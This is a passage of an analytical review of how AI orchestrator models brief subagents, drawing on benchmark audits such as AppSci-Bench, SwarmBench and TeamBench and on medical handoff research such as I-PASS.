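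The first figure depends on the mix of tasks. Of the 292 builds, 166 had no attachments, so this loss couldn't occur in them, and adding more such tasks would lower the percentage without improving any brief. The 23.0% is the most useful figure for judging orchestrators, while the 53.7% helps a developer decide what to fix first.

The last calculation's total of 54 adds the 29 hand-off losses to the 25 failures with answer fields, which seems to leave out the two implementation errors with attachments. Including them would lower the share slightly, to 29/56, or 51.8%. More importantly, the calculation averages two very different results, since hand-off losses caused 29 of the 31 attachment failures and none of the 25 failures with answer fields.

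The audit counted builds, and one build can involve many briefs, so none of these percentages measures the share of briefs with an omission. In one build, GPT-OSS-120B called the coding subagent 32 times.

### Differences between models

Each of the seven models made 18 builds with attachments, six of them for contract review. The scores below are averages for contract review in the setting where the orchestrator also writes its own tests and uses them to improve the program.

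| Model | Hand-off losses in 18 builds | Contract-review score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 0.00 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that strong models are "largely immune", but the samples are small. A model that loses the field 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of keeping it in all 18 builds. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 could be chance, but the difference between Opus 5 and GPT-OSS-120B is too large for that to be likely.

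They also argue that the design of their system can't be solely to blame, because even the weaker models lose the field only intermittently. This is less convincing for contract review, where Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had no losses. The other five models lost the field in 24 of their 30 builds, or 80% of the time.

### What the missing name cost

The contract-review builds with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18, and the rest averaged 0.44. Part of this 0.26-point gap reflects weaker models rather than the missing name, because the models that lost the name most often also tend to score lower for other reasons.

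In the published counts, 18 contract-review builds had no losses, and Opus 5 and Kimi K3 made 12 of them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had at most four losses in six builds, so together they made at least four of the other six. The three weakest models therefore made at most two.

A rough calculation can remove Opus 5 and Kimi K3 from the comparison. Their average in the table is 0.555, and if that holds for all 12 of their builds, the other six must have averaged

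(18 × 0.44 − 12 × 0.555) / 6 = 0.21

That is only 0.03 above the builds with a loss. But the table covers just one of the two settings, and the result is sensitive to this. If the 12 builds averaged 0.50 overall, the other six would have averaged 0.32, which is 0.14 above the builds with a loss. On these figures, leaving out the two strongest models removes roughly half to nine-tenths of the 0.26 gap. Some of the rest probably comes from differences between the models, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of those six builds.

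The missing name must have done some harm, because a subagent can't properly review a contract it can't open. Measuring the harm would require adding the name to the same brief and running the subagent again, much as Chen did with a rule missing from a summary. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their subagent the interface specification as a file, but they haven't reported the effect.

Three of the models also ran in other systems: Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. In these systems, the agent that writes the code can read the interface file directly, and all 54 programs that needed attachments could read them. This supports the view that the hand-off caused the losses, although these systems also have different tools and Claude Code used more tokens on average.

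A difference in overall scores between two systems is poor evidence about their briefs. Opus 5 never lost the field, yet with the self-testing setting on, it scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the benchmark's own system. With that setting off, it scored lower in Claude Code (51.7%) than in the benchmark's system (55.7%).

### Why a search for exact names undercounts

The search covers only items with an exact name. In the refund example, it would work well for item 1, the file name `refunds.py`, but not for a rule like "never test on the live account", which an orchestrator can phrase in many ways. Srivastava and colleagues say that their orchestrators also failed to pass on business rules, customers' answers and test conditions, and that most of this loss is hard to measure.

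The audit also covers only programs that failed. If the orchestrator left out `file_data` but the subagent guessed the name or found it in a file, the code contains the name and the build counts as a success. The 23.0% therefore includes only omissions that broke something, and the rate of all omissions could be higher.

Some faulty briefs also count as good, because any mention of the name is enough, even if the surrounding instructions are confusing. If the orchestrator supplied the name only after the subagent had written the code, the failure counts as an implementation error.

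The method carries little risk of overcounting, because the program needs the exact field name and a paraphrase won't work. Field names are easy to trace, like the distinctive facts that researchers sometimes plant in a model's context. The method is much less useful for constraints, because a brief can repeat a constraint word for word without conveying that it is binding.

### Incomplete briefs among other failures

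In programming agents, incomplete briefs seem to be far less common than other coordination failures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, examined 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could start subagents. Two annotators independently labelled each run and recorded 804 coordination failures, of which 23 (2.9%) were incomplete briefs. Another 267 were conflicts over shared files and environments, and in 154 the orchestrator spent too much of its time or budget on delegated work.

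Some other categories also involve briefing. In 25 cases, a replacement subagent repeated earlier work because it hadn't received its predecessor's findings. In five, subagents building connected parts had no agreed interface. For example, one wrote code that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Four more hand-offs lost information or contained too much to be useful, including an 80,000-character brief whose recipient repeated the investigation and ran out of time before writing the program. Together with the 23 incomplete briefs, these make 57 failures, or 7.1%.

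The 2.9% is compatible with the 23.0% from AppSci-Bench. The first figure is a share of failures, so it would fall if agents overwrote one another's files more often, even if their briefs stayed the same. The annotators also had no list of what each brief should contain, which makes omissions easy to miss. The Claude Code and Kimi Code runs used Opus 5 and Kimi K3, the two models with no losses in the AppSci-Bench audit.

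The annotators caught at least one omission that the tests missed. An orchestrator didn't tell a subagent to update the list of functions that a software package makes available. The subagent returned the file unchanged, and the package still passed every test.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes incomplete delegation as a central source of errors in a simulated company with 11 specialised agents, but doesn't report how often it occurred. Agents received tasks without the article text, code branch or file they were supposed to work on. The agent in charge of the knowledge base did considerably better when it started a task than when it received one from a colleague.

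### Wrong details in a complete brief

A brief can contain everything the subagent needs and still mislead it. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts such as the release years of five listed titles, without mentioning that the titles were all books. In some runs the model searched the web itself, and in others it had to delegate the searches to subagents.

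One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which was right for the song but didn't answer the user's question. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked for the year of a film. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913.

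GPT-5 was filling gaps from memory. When it had to delegate and said whether a title was a book, a film or something else, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% for books newer than its training data. On the newer books, it got 91% of the years right when it searched for itself and 60% when it had to delegate. Wrong details may not explain all of the drop in accuracy on years, because Stojanovska and colleagues also found that subagents failed to report web pages they couldn't open.

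An omission check would pass the brief about the song, since it includes the title and the request for the release year, and a search for exact names would pass it too. The brief breaches Grice's maxim of quality, and a scorer can detect this only by checking each added detail against the information the orchestrator had.

### Developers' accounts

Companies that run these systems have many more records than outside researchers do, but they publish little about what briefs contain. Their accounts describe their own products, and the three discussed here include no counts of what briefs leave out.

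Anthropic's June 2025 post about Claude's research feature gives an example of a vague brief, "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers found problems like these by watching agents step by step in simulations. In the live product, they monitor patterns of decisions and interactions but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. That kind of monitoring could show that an orchestrator had started too many subagents, but not that a brief lacked a constraint.

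In 2026, GitHub described changes to Copilot CLI, its programming agent for the command line. The company used language models to analyse complete records of sessions and found that the orchestrator was delegating simple tasks it could have done itself. Sometimes the brief already contained everything the subagent needed, but the subagent searched the code again. GitHub changed the orchestrator's instructions so that it delegates more selectively. Each brief should now include what the user asked for, what the orchestrator already knows, which part the subagent is responsible for, and what result to return.

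In a test on live users, tool failures per session fell by 23%, and waiting time in the slowest sessions fell by 5%. GitHub found no loss of quality. But GitHub changed both how often the orchestrator delegates and what it writes to subagents, so these results don't show that the briefs improved. Fewer delegations alone could have reduced the failures.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends that many businesses merge their subagents back into one main agent. In comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent that loaded written instructions as needed often produced better results than a team of subagents, in many cases faster and at lower cost. It still recommends subagents for parallel work, jobs that would overfill one context window, and agents that struggle with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

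Merging agents removes the brief, so nothing can be lost in the hand-off. But the article doesn't show that poor briefs held the subagents back. It also attributes the problems to designs in which each team in a company builds its own subagent, so that the system copies the organisation chart.

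## What benchmarks of whole multi-agent systems show about briefs

Tracing a lost item through the records of a run is slow, and most researchers who compare orchestrators instead give each one the same tasks and score what the whole system produces. A faulty brief can lower that score, but so can a poor division of the task, a weak subagent or a mistake in combining the subagents' reports. Such a benchmark provides evidence about briefs only if someone scores the text of the briefs or changes the briefs while holding everything else constant.

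### A judge that reads the delegation

*SwarmBench*, from August 2026, scores the text of the briefs. It has 400 tasks of eight types, including mathematics, downloading the right versions of files, and finding the cause of a software failure. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer on its own, so it has to delegate. All orchestrators choose their subagents from the same six cheaper models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and can read a short description of each.

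GPT-5.4 had the best final results, averaging 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Qwen3-30B-A3B came last with 25.2. Two of the three task types meant to test delegation were almost too hard to be useful, because when nearly every run fails, the scores are unlikely to reflect better briefs. The best score was 10.3 in a treasure hunt, where the orchestrator directs scouts and carriers around a map, and 10.0 in finding the cause of a failure.

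A model judge also reads the record of each run and gives separate scores from 0 to 100 for splitting the task, for creating subagents and delegating to them, and for combining their reports. Its instructions tell it to ignore whether the final answer was correct. For delegation, it looks for:

- roles that are specific, necessary and don't overlap
- a description of what each subagent should discover, verify or put together
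- a model that suits the role
- signs that the orchestrator considered the model descriptions before choosing
- a concrete, bounded task that the subagent can act on
- a number of subagents that the task justifies

The judge deducts points for vague roles such as "help me think", for subtasks too broad for one subagent, and for duplicated work. A score of 90 or more means excellent delegation, and 70 to 89 means good, with minor problems.

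The text of the brief therefore affects the score, but no rubric item covers whether the subagent gets the facts and constraints it needs. In the refund example, the coder's brief without item 6 (use only the test account) would probably score well, because it describes a specific role and a concrete task and leaves the review to another agent. The judge could notice the missing rule in the record, but its instructions don't include checking for it. Missing items are also hard to interpret here, because the system hides part of the task material from the orchestrator.

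The score also mixes briefing with the choice of model, so a sloppy brief to a well-chosen model could get the same 75 as a careful brief to a badly chosen one.

To check the judge, one person scored 50 runs of each task type. The person's delegation scores correlated with the judge's at 0.77, or 0.68 when comparing only how they ranked the runs. That is decent agreement about which delegations were better overall, but it doesn't show that either would catch an omission. Because only one person scored the runs, we also can't tell how closely two people would agree.

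The researchers then gave orchestrators notes from earlier runs, consisting of general workflows, short tips and profiles of how well each subagent model did on each kind of task. With GPT-5.4 as orchestrator, the score for finding the cause of a failure rose from 10.0 to 16.4. The average over four task types fell by 2.5 points without the model profiles, 1.8 without the tips and 1.2 without the workflows. Repeated runs of single task types had standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.6 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Still, knowing which subagent model to choose seems to have helped at least as much as advice on how to instruct it.

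### Full marks for a nearly empty brief

*MS-Eval* (October 2026) mostly tests when an orchestrator delegates and to whom. Its authors wrote an expected plan for each of 166 office tasks. They judged that 89 of the tasks need subagents and that one agent can do the other 77 efficiently. Two rates follow from this:

under-delegation rate = tasks that need subagents but got none / all tasks that need subagents

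over-delegation rate = tasks that don't need subagents but got some / all tasks that don't need them

A subagent that only helps with planning doesn't count. GPT-5.6 Sol under-delegated on 7.8% of the tasks that needed subagents and over-delegated on 93.5% of those that didn't. Kimi K3 delegated far less often, under-delegating on 50.5% and over-delegating on 16.8%. Neither rate depends on what the orchestrators wrote to their subagents.

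The benchmark also compares the subagents that the orchestrator started with those in the expected plan. A model labels each subagent by its job, such as "excel" or "yahoo-finance", and groups subagents that work on the same subtask into one unit. A program then pairs as many units as possible. If E is the number of units the orchestrator created, G the number in the plan and m the number of pairs, all summed over tasks, then

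precision = m / E

recall = m / G

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one task, a student wants a survey of about five papers on language models, with a spreadsheet and a slide deck. The last stage of the expected plan has two subagents, one for each file. The student requires the spreadsheet to have three named sheets, paper IDs without a prefix or version number, and plain values instead of formulas.

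Suppose an orchestrator starts the two subagents with the briefs "Create Survey_Data.xlsx" and "Create NLP_Survey.pptx". The labels are "excel" and "ppt", and both match the plan. For this stage, E, G and m are all 2, so precision, recall and F1 are all 100%. But the spreadsheet subagent has received neither the papers nor any of the student's rules. A blank brief might give the labelling model too little information, but the model only needs enough text to recognise the job.

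The expected plan for this task includes good advice about briefs. The orchestrator should give each subagent that reads a paper a self-contained instruction with the paper's ID and exact title, never "only an ordinal such as 'paper row 3'". The orchestrator's standing instructions also call for background, explicit constraints and acceptance criteria in every brief. None of the metrics measures whether the orchestrator follows this advice.

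Bad briefs can still lower the benchmark's overall index, called MSQ, by making tasks fail. The index multiplies F1 by the average of three comparisons with a single agent:

MSQ = F1 × (U_success + U_steps + U_cost) / 3

U_success is the team's success rate divided by the sum of the team's rate and the single agent's rate, so a value of 1/2 means they did equally well. The step and cost comparisons work similarly. If the orchestrator chooses every subagent correctly and the team matches the single agent on all three comparisons, MSQ is 0.50. If bad briefs then halve the team's success rate, U_success falls to 1/3, but the step and cost comparisons could stay at 1/2 because they cover only solved tasks. MSQ would then fall by only 0.06, to (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.44.

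In one experiment, choosing the right subagents improved success very little. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash decided for itself how to use three general types of subagent, its F1 was 27.1%. Giving it the expected plan raised F1 to 92.5% but U_success only from 48.7% to 49.6%, still just below the single agent's level. The plan in the survey example describes each subtask in detail, so it also supplies much of the brief. The two success figures cover different sets of tasks (49 and 88), because each includes only tasks on which the orchestrator delegated. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat F1 as a measure of how useful delegation is.

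The paper also compares 1,328 pairs of runs, covering eight models on every task with and without subagents available, and judges whether the team version was better or worse and why. In 559 pairs (42%), the paper traces the difference to the work of an orchestrator that had started no subagents, so briefs can't explain the difference in those pairs.

Delegation did cause many of the other failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45 tasks with subagents available that it had solved alone, and the paper attributes 33 of these failures to errors that spread from one subagent to the rest. In one case, the subagents that built the final files relied on a data-analysis subagent's summary that had lost information, so the loss occurred in a report rather than a brief. The paper's closest category to a bad brief is "misdirected delegation", which includes subtasks that drift from the user's specification, but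 also wrong tools and unsuitable subagents.

### Flat results in 23,375 runs

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether orchestrators delegate better when they know more about the other models. Eleven models worked on GAIA questions, customer-service conversations from τ-bench and function-calling tasks from BFCL. Each could hand a subtask to another model, which received only the text of the subtask and its own system prompt. That text is a brief, but *DecisionBench* did not score it.

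Every task ran under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs. Routing accuracy is the share of delegations that went to the model with the best earlier record on the skill involved.

| What the orchestrator knew about the other models | Routing accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on public claims and rankings, in its prompt | 7.5% |
| Statistics from earlier runs, in its prompt | 20.8% |
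| Descriptions by two model judges, in its prompt | 15.5% |
| The same statistics, but only on request | 29.5% |

Final quality hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated differences from the names-only condition were at most 0.010, and none was statistically significant. Gao and colleagues conclude that an evaluation based only on final quality would miss real differences in how models orchestrate. That is a fair conclusion, but the same numbers could also mean that this measure of routing accuracy has little to do with success.

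Delegation was probably too rare to decide between the two, since average final quality would look much the same whether the orchestrators wrote excellent briefs or terrible ones. On τ-bench, the orchestrators called another model 89 times in 7,260 runs. If all 89 briefs had been useless, the average success rate could have dropped by at most about 1.2 percentage points. Delegation was more common on GAIA, with 0.41 calls per task in the names-only condition, but fell to 0.19 when statistics were available on request.

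Individual models' results sometimes changed a lot. When statistics were available on request, Gemini 3 Flash's score on GAIA rose from 40.6% to 57.1%, and its routing accuracy rose from 11% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 4.5 points under the same condition. The researchers ran each combination of model, benchmark and condition only once, so these cases are suggestive at best.

The paper also estimates how well "perfect delegation" would do, assuming that the orchestrator hands each whole task to the model with the best record on that task's main skill.

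| Benchmark | Actual score, names only | Estimated ceiling | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 26.9 |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15.3 |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31.3 |

These 15 to 31 points aren't an estimate of what better briefs could achieve. The calculation assumes that the chosen model succeeds as often as it did in earlier runs, so it doesn't account for anything lost in the handoff. Much of the gain also comes from replacing weak models with strong ones. On GAIA, the estimate for MiniMax-M2.5 rises from 17% to 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, already at 93%, can improve very little.

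A final score tests briefs better if it covers only tasks on which the orchestrator delegated and the answer depended on the subagent's work. Even then, the result can be good despite a bad brief.

### Training an orchestrator to delegate

SearchSwarm and AOrchestra present systems rather than benchmarks, but both report ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes.

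Lan and colleagues tested SearchSwarm's instructions, including the advice on briefs, with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure facts on the web. The model scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a delegation tool and only a technical description of the tool's inputs, and 57.7% with the full instructions.

The 7.7-point gain in the last step can't be attributed to better briefs alone, because the full instructions also encourage the orchestrator to delegate more, tell it to keep the main decisions to itself, and require subagents to cite their sources. The model did start subagents much more often. Measuring the effect of the briefing advice would require removing only that advice.

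Lan and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Tongyi DeepResearch, which never delegated when it merely received the instructions. They did this in three steps:

1. They recorded runs in which models answered research questions under the full instructions. In some runs, one model played both roles. In others, a stronger orchestrator worked with weaker subagents, whose unreliable reports forced it to divide tasks and check results more carefully.
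2. They kept only runs that ended in a correct answer, and removed samples with faults such as repeated tool calls or invented citations.
3. They trained the model to reproduce what the orchestrators and subagents had written, including the briefs, but not the search results or other tool outputs.

This filter is a crude test of briefs because it keeps all those from successful runs and discards all those from failed runs, regardless of their quality. The Fulton Hogan brief omitted the user's question, but its run reached the right answer, so the filter could keep it as a good example. Questions with a single factual answer also contain few prohibitions that a subagent could break, so the filter does little to teach the model to pass prohibitions on.

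The trained model, SearchSwarm-30B-A3B, scored 73.3% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, up from 46.7% for the original model. With delegation switched off, the trained model scored 53.3% and the original scored 46.5%. So about a quarter of the improvement remains without any briefs. The rest could come from better briefs, the additional context windows, or subagents that search more skilfully.

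### Changing only the context

AOrchestra allows its orchestrator only two actions, to delegate or to finish. Each delegation has a separate field for context, so the orchestrator deliberately chooses what context to give the subagent, though it may choose poorly.

The small GAIA test by Ruan and colleagues comes closer than any other ablation here to isolating the brief. It changed only the context field and kept the subagent's model, tools and system prompt the same. But the researchers scored the system's final answer, and the orchestrator had up to ten attempts at each question, so a second brief could make up for a poor first one.

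Another of their experiments changed the orchestrator but kept the same subagent model. With Gemini 3 Flash subagents, the system answered 57.0% of GAIA questions correctly when Qwen3-8B was the orchestrator. After training on 2,000 runs orchestrated by Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B reached 68.5%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.0% as orchestrator.

This 23-point range reflects how much the orchestrator matters when the subagents are equally capable, but the effect of the briefs can't be separated out because the orchestrators also divided the questions differently and chose different tools. Persistence probably contributed too. The trained Qwen3-8B made 56% more attempts than the untrained version, and the average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. A cleaner experiment would have two orchestrators write briefs for the same subtask and give both briefs to the same subagent.

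### When each agent has only part of the information

Some benchmarks divide the information among agents, so that a task can succeed only if they pass it on. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces the division with operating-system permissions. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything. An executor edits the files without seeing the full requirements, and a verifier approves or rejects the result. In 161 of the 851 task templates, critical constraints appear only in the full requirements, so the executor has to learn them from the planner.

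In 792 runs on 15 tasks, Kim and colleagues also found that an average of 79% of the critical words and values from the requirements appeared in the planner's channel and 24% in the executor's tool inputs and outputs. If the planner's channel consists of its messages to the executor, those messages omitted about a fifth of the critical material. The 24% is a minimum, because an executor can obey a constraint without repeating its wording in a command.

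Relying on the verifier to catch the resulting errors would be risky. Verifiers had the full requirements, yet they approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests, excluding runs in which they gave no verdict.

Removing the planner lowered the average partial score by 2.4 points in a test with Gemini 3 Flash. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs of six models on 28 TeamBench tasks and found that removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points. Both results come from comparing a planner's messages with no messages, so they suggest that a briefing helps but don't measure how good the planners' briefings were.

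In other benchmarks, no orchestrator starts with all the information, so the agents have to share what they know with each other. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions in which each agent has some private information. *Consilience* (2026) reports that in tests of 15 models, groups often chose the wrong answer even though their members had enough information between them. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports from 1,620 experiments that agents shared information actively but failed to combine what they received. A more complete brief wouldn't fix that failure, because it happens after the message arrives. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) is relevant to leakage because it adds privacy to the problem of managing information between agents.

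### How the benchmarks compare

PerspectiveGap checks each fragment of a brief against an answer key. None of the systems and benchmarks below does that.

| System or benchmark | What it scores | Does the brief's text enter the score? | Likely effect of a bad brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SwarmBench* | Final result, plus a judge's ratings of the orchestration | Yes, but the rubric has no item for needed facts or constraints | Vagueness lowers the delegation rating; an omission may not |
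| *MS-Eval* | When and to whom the orchestrator delegates, plus success, steps and cost | Only as a clue to the subagent's job | None on the match with the plan; MSQ falls somewhat if tasks fail |
| *DecisionBench* | Final result, cost, delay and choice of model | No | Small, because orchestrators rarely delegate |
| SearchSwarm | Final answer | No | A wrong answer, unless the orchestrator recovers |
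| AOrchestra | Final answer and cost | No, but one test changes only the context | A wrong answer or extra attempts |
| *TeamBench* | Automatic tests and the verifier's verdicts | No, but a separate analysis counts critical words and values | Failed tests, which the verifier often misses |
| HiddenBench | The group's decision | No orchestrator writes a brief | Not applicable |
| *Silo-Bench* | How well agents solve a task with divided information | No orchestrator hands out the information | Not applicable |

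## Comparison with handoffs between people

In AppSci-Bench, orchestrators lost the attachment field in 23.0% of the builds that needed it. We can judge whether that is a lot by comparing it with how often people lose information when they hand over work. Much of the research on this comes from hospitals, where staff going off shift have to brief their replacements on every patient. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) mentions a 1995 case in Tampa in which surgeons amputated a man's wrong leg. A clerk had entered the wrong leg in the records, and one nurse's handoff to the next did not mention the error.

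A doctor ending a shift hands over all of a patient's care and the responsibility for it, whereas an orchestrator hands over part of a job and gets a report back. The need set is therefore wider at a shift change, and leakage is less of a worry.

### I-PASS in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a programme called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. The letters stand for what each handoff should contain:

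- illness severity
- patient summary
- action list
- situation awareness and contingency plans
- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back

Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year. Nurses looked for errors in the records of 10,740 admissions and in reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

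| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that harmed a patient | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% across the nine hospitals, or by about 17% without the one hospital whose rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8. Errors did not fall significantly at three hospitals, although handoffs improved at all nine.

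Better handoffs probably caused the fall. Unpreventable harm barely changed, as one would expect if the programme worked by preventing mistakes. But the study had no control group, the nurses knew which period they were in, and the two doctors agreed on only about 70% of their classifications. The hospitals also introduced workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign along with the five letters, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training. The test of SearchSwarm's full instructions had the same problem.

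Nurses measured the handoffs themselves by checking 432 written documents for nine kinds of information, such as allergies, medicines and a to-do list, and 207 recorded conversations for five kinds. All 14 became more common, while the time spent per patient hardly changed (2.4 minutes before and 2.5 after).

Checking whether a handoff document has a medication list resembles checking a brief for Anthropic's four elements. It doesn't show whether the list includes the drug that matters that night. Medication lists became more common, but the small drop in medication errors could easily be due to chance. Many of those errors probably had nothing to do with handoffs.

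One scoring rule for doctors' handoffs would be worth copying for briefs. A contingency plan counted as present if the doctor wrote that no complications were likely, and a to-do list counted if it said "nothing to do". A blank space could mean either that there was nothing to report or that the doctor forgot. In the earlier example, two shops sent their coders identical briefs, although only one had a rule about the live account. If the other shop's orchestrator had to write "the provider has no live account yet", the briefs would differ, but someone would still have to check that the statement was true.

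Researchers have since found it easier to improve handoffs than to show that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 electronic handoffs before the programme and at four points over the next 18 months. Eight of nine elements improved and stayed better, but they found no significant change in readmissions or complications. Complications such as blood clots are rare and have many causes, so the study could have missed a real benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports improvements in every element at a Sudanese teaching hospital. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites other studies that found lasting gains in safety, and points out that the evidence is clearer for doctors in training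 than for experienced ones.

### Half of the essential items

The closest human equivalent of PerspectiveGap is a simulation at the University Hospitals of Geneva. Thirty doctors each received a standard handoff about four patients and started a night shift. They could read the electronic records, and a nurse phoned four times, twice about patients who were new to them. Each doctor then had to leave and hand all six patients to a researcher playing a colleague. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024) scored these handoffs against an answer key of what each should contain, which three senior doctors had agreed on in advance.

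The doctors passed on 51.9% of the essential items (coverage), and only 37.2% of what they said was on the experts' list (precision). Coverage ranged from 16% to 68% across sets of handoffs. Senior doctors, who had an average of 6.5 more years of experience, did no better than juniors. Longer handoffs covered more of the list and also had a higher share of relevant items.

GPT-5.5 scored 96.2% on both measures in PerspectiveGap's assignment format, but it only had to sort passages that somebody had already separated. The Geneva doctors had to pick out the facts themselves, from memory and from the records, in the middle of a shift, and only two of the 30 had any training in handoffs. The score is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than the doctors at handing over work.

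The Geneva key is also debatable. Huber and colleagues cite earlier research in which individual experts' answers differed from a group's consensus by 59%. A different panel might have drawn up a noticeably different list, and some of the "irrelevant" 63% would then have counted as relevant. A missing category isn't always a fault either. Doctors didn't mention possible complications in 54% of the handoffs, but the experts' lists had no such item for three of the eight cases.

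### What the receiver took away

Another method is to ask the person who received the handoff. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed junior doctors at the University of Chicago about 72 patients. Doctors who had gone off duty predicted what their replacements would name as the most important information about each patient, and the replacements then gave their own answers. For 60% of patients, the most important information had not reached the replacement, although the first doctor believed it had.

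This 60% may include facts that were in the written handoff, so it is not an omission rate. Both doctors could look at the handoff during the interview, and a written fact could still count as a failure because the second doctor thought other things mattered more. A brief can fail the same way if it buries a prohibition among fifteen preferences.

In handoffs between people, tasks were successfully communicated 65% of the time and advice about what might go wrong 69% of the time, but plain facts only 38% of the time. The models tested in PerspectiveGap also often left out shared background.

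The doctors still rated these handoffs highly, so the receiver's satisfaction is a poor measure of quality. A subagent that reports that it had everything it needed may be just as wrong, since it can't see what the orchestrator left out.

### Overestimating the listener

A well-known psychological explanation for such failures is that people find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of famous songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers, who could hear the tunes in their heads, predicted that listeners would name about half of the songs, but the listeners named only 3 out of 120.

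*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) measured the same thing with speech. In 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, one person said an ambiguous phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four meanings, for instance suspicion or curiosity. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Speakers thought they had succeeded 70% of the time, and listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time. The researchers then played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese. The speakers expected these listeners to understand half of the phrases, but the Americans understood 35%.

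Confidence correlated only weakly with success (0.23 for the speakers), so it was of little help in finding the failures. An orchestrator's confidence in its brief may be no better as a measure, though that would need testing. According to the paper, the results apply directly to one-way messages such as emails and notes, and more tentatively to conversation.

Knowing the intended meaning can't be the whole reason speakers overestimate how well they are understood. The listeners, who didn't know the intended meaning, overestimated their understanding even more than the speakers did. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers who had been told the speaker's intention. If knowledge alone caused the error, they should have made it too, but they showed no consistent tendency to overestimate. Keysar suggested in the University of Chicago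 Chronicle that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they chose the numbers.

Something similar could happen to an orchestrator, which has the whole conversation in its context window when it writes a brief and has to work out which parts the subagent lacks. The AppSci-Bench audit fits this account in one respect. Some orchestrators left out field names that were in their own standing instructions, but the audit found no case of one leaving out names it had learned from the customer. Perhaps the models treated the standing instructions as something every agent had, but they may equally have lost track of a detail they read much earlier.

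The building game experiment by VanderHoeven and colleagues is a reason for doubt. Performance had already dropped steeply when every player could see everything, so most of the loss can't come from a director overestimating what the builder could see.

Chang's method would provide a more direct test. After writing a brief, an orchestrator would predict which questions about the task the subagent could answer from it, and the researchers would then ask the subagent those questions. If the orchestrator consistently overestimated what the subagent could answer, it would be making the same mistake as the doctors. Varying the reader would also be useful. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* mentions earlier work in which people overestimated close friends' understanding more than other listeners'. An orchestrator that briefs a copy of itself is writing for a reader that has the same training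 but has not seen the conversation, and its briefs might be more cryptic than those it writes for a different model.

### Information that only one person has

Stasser and Titus studied a different source of loss in 1985. They gave groups of students profiles of candidates for student body president. Some facts went to every member and others to only one, so that the best candidate looked best only when the group put all the facts together. The groups usually failed to combine the facts because they spent much of their time discussing what everyone already knew.

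Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each member who knows a fact brings it up with probability p, and n members know it, the chance that anyone mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a four-person group has an independent 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to find a fact more convincing when others confirm it.

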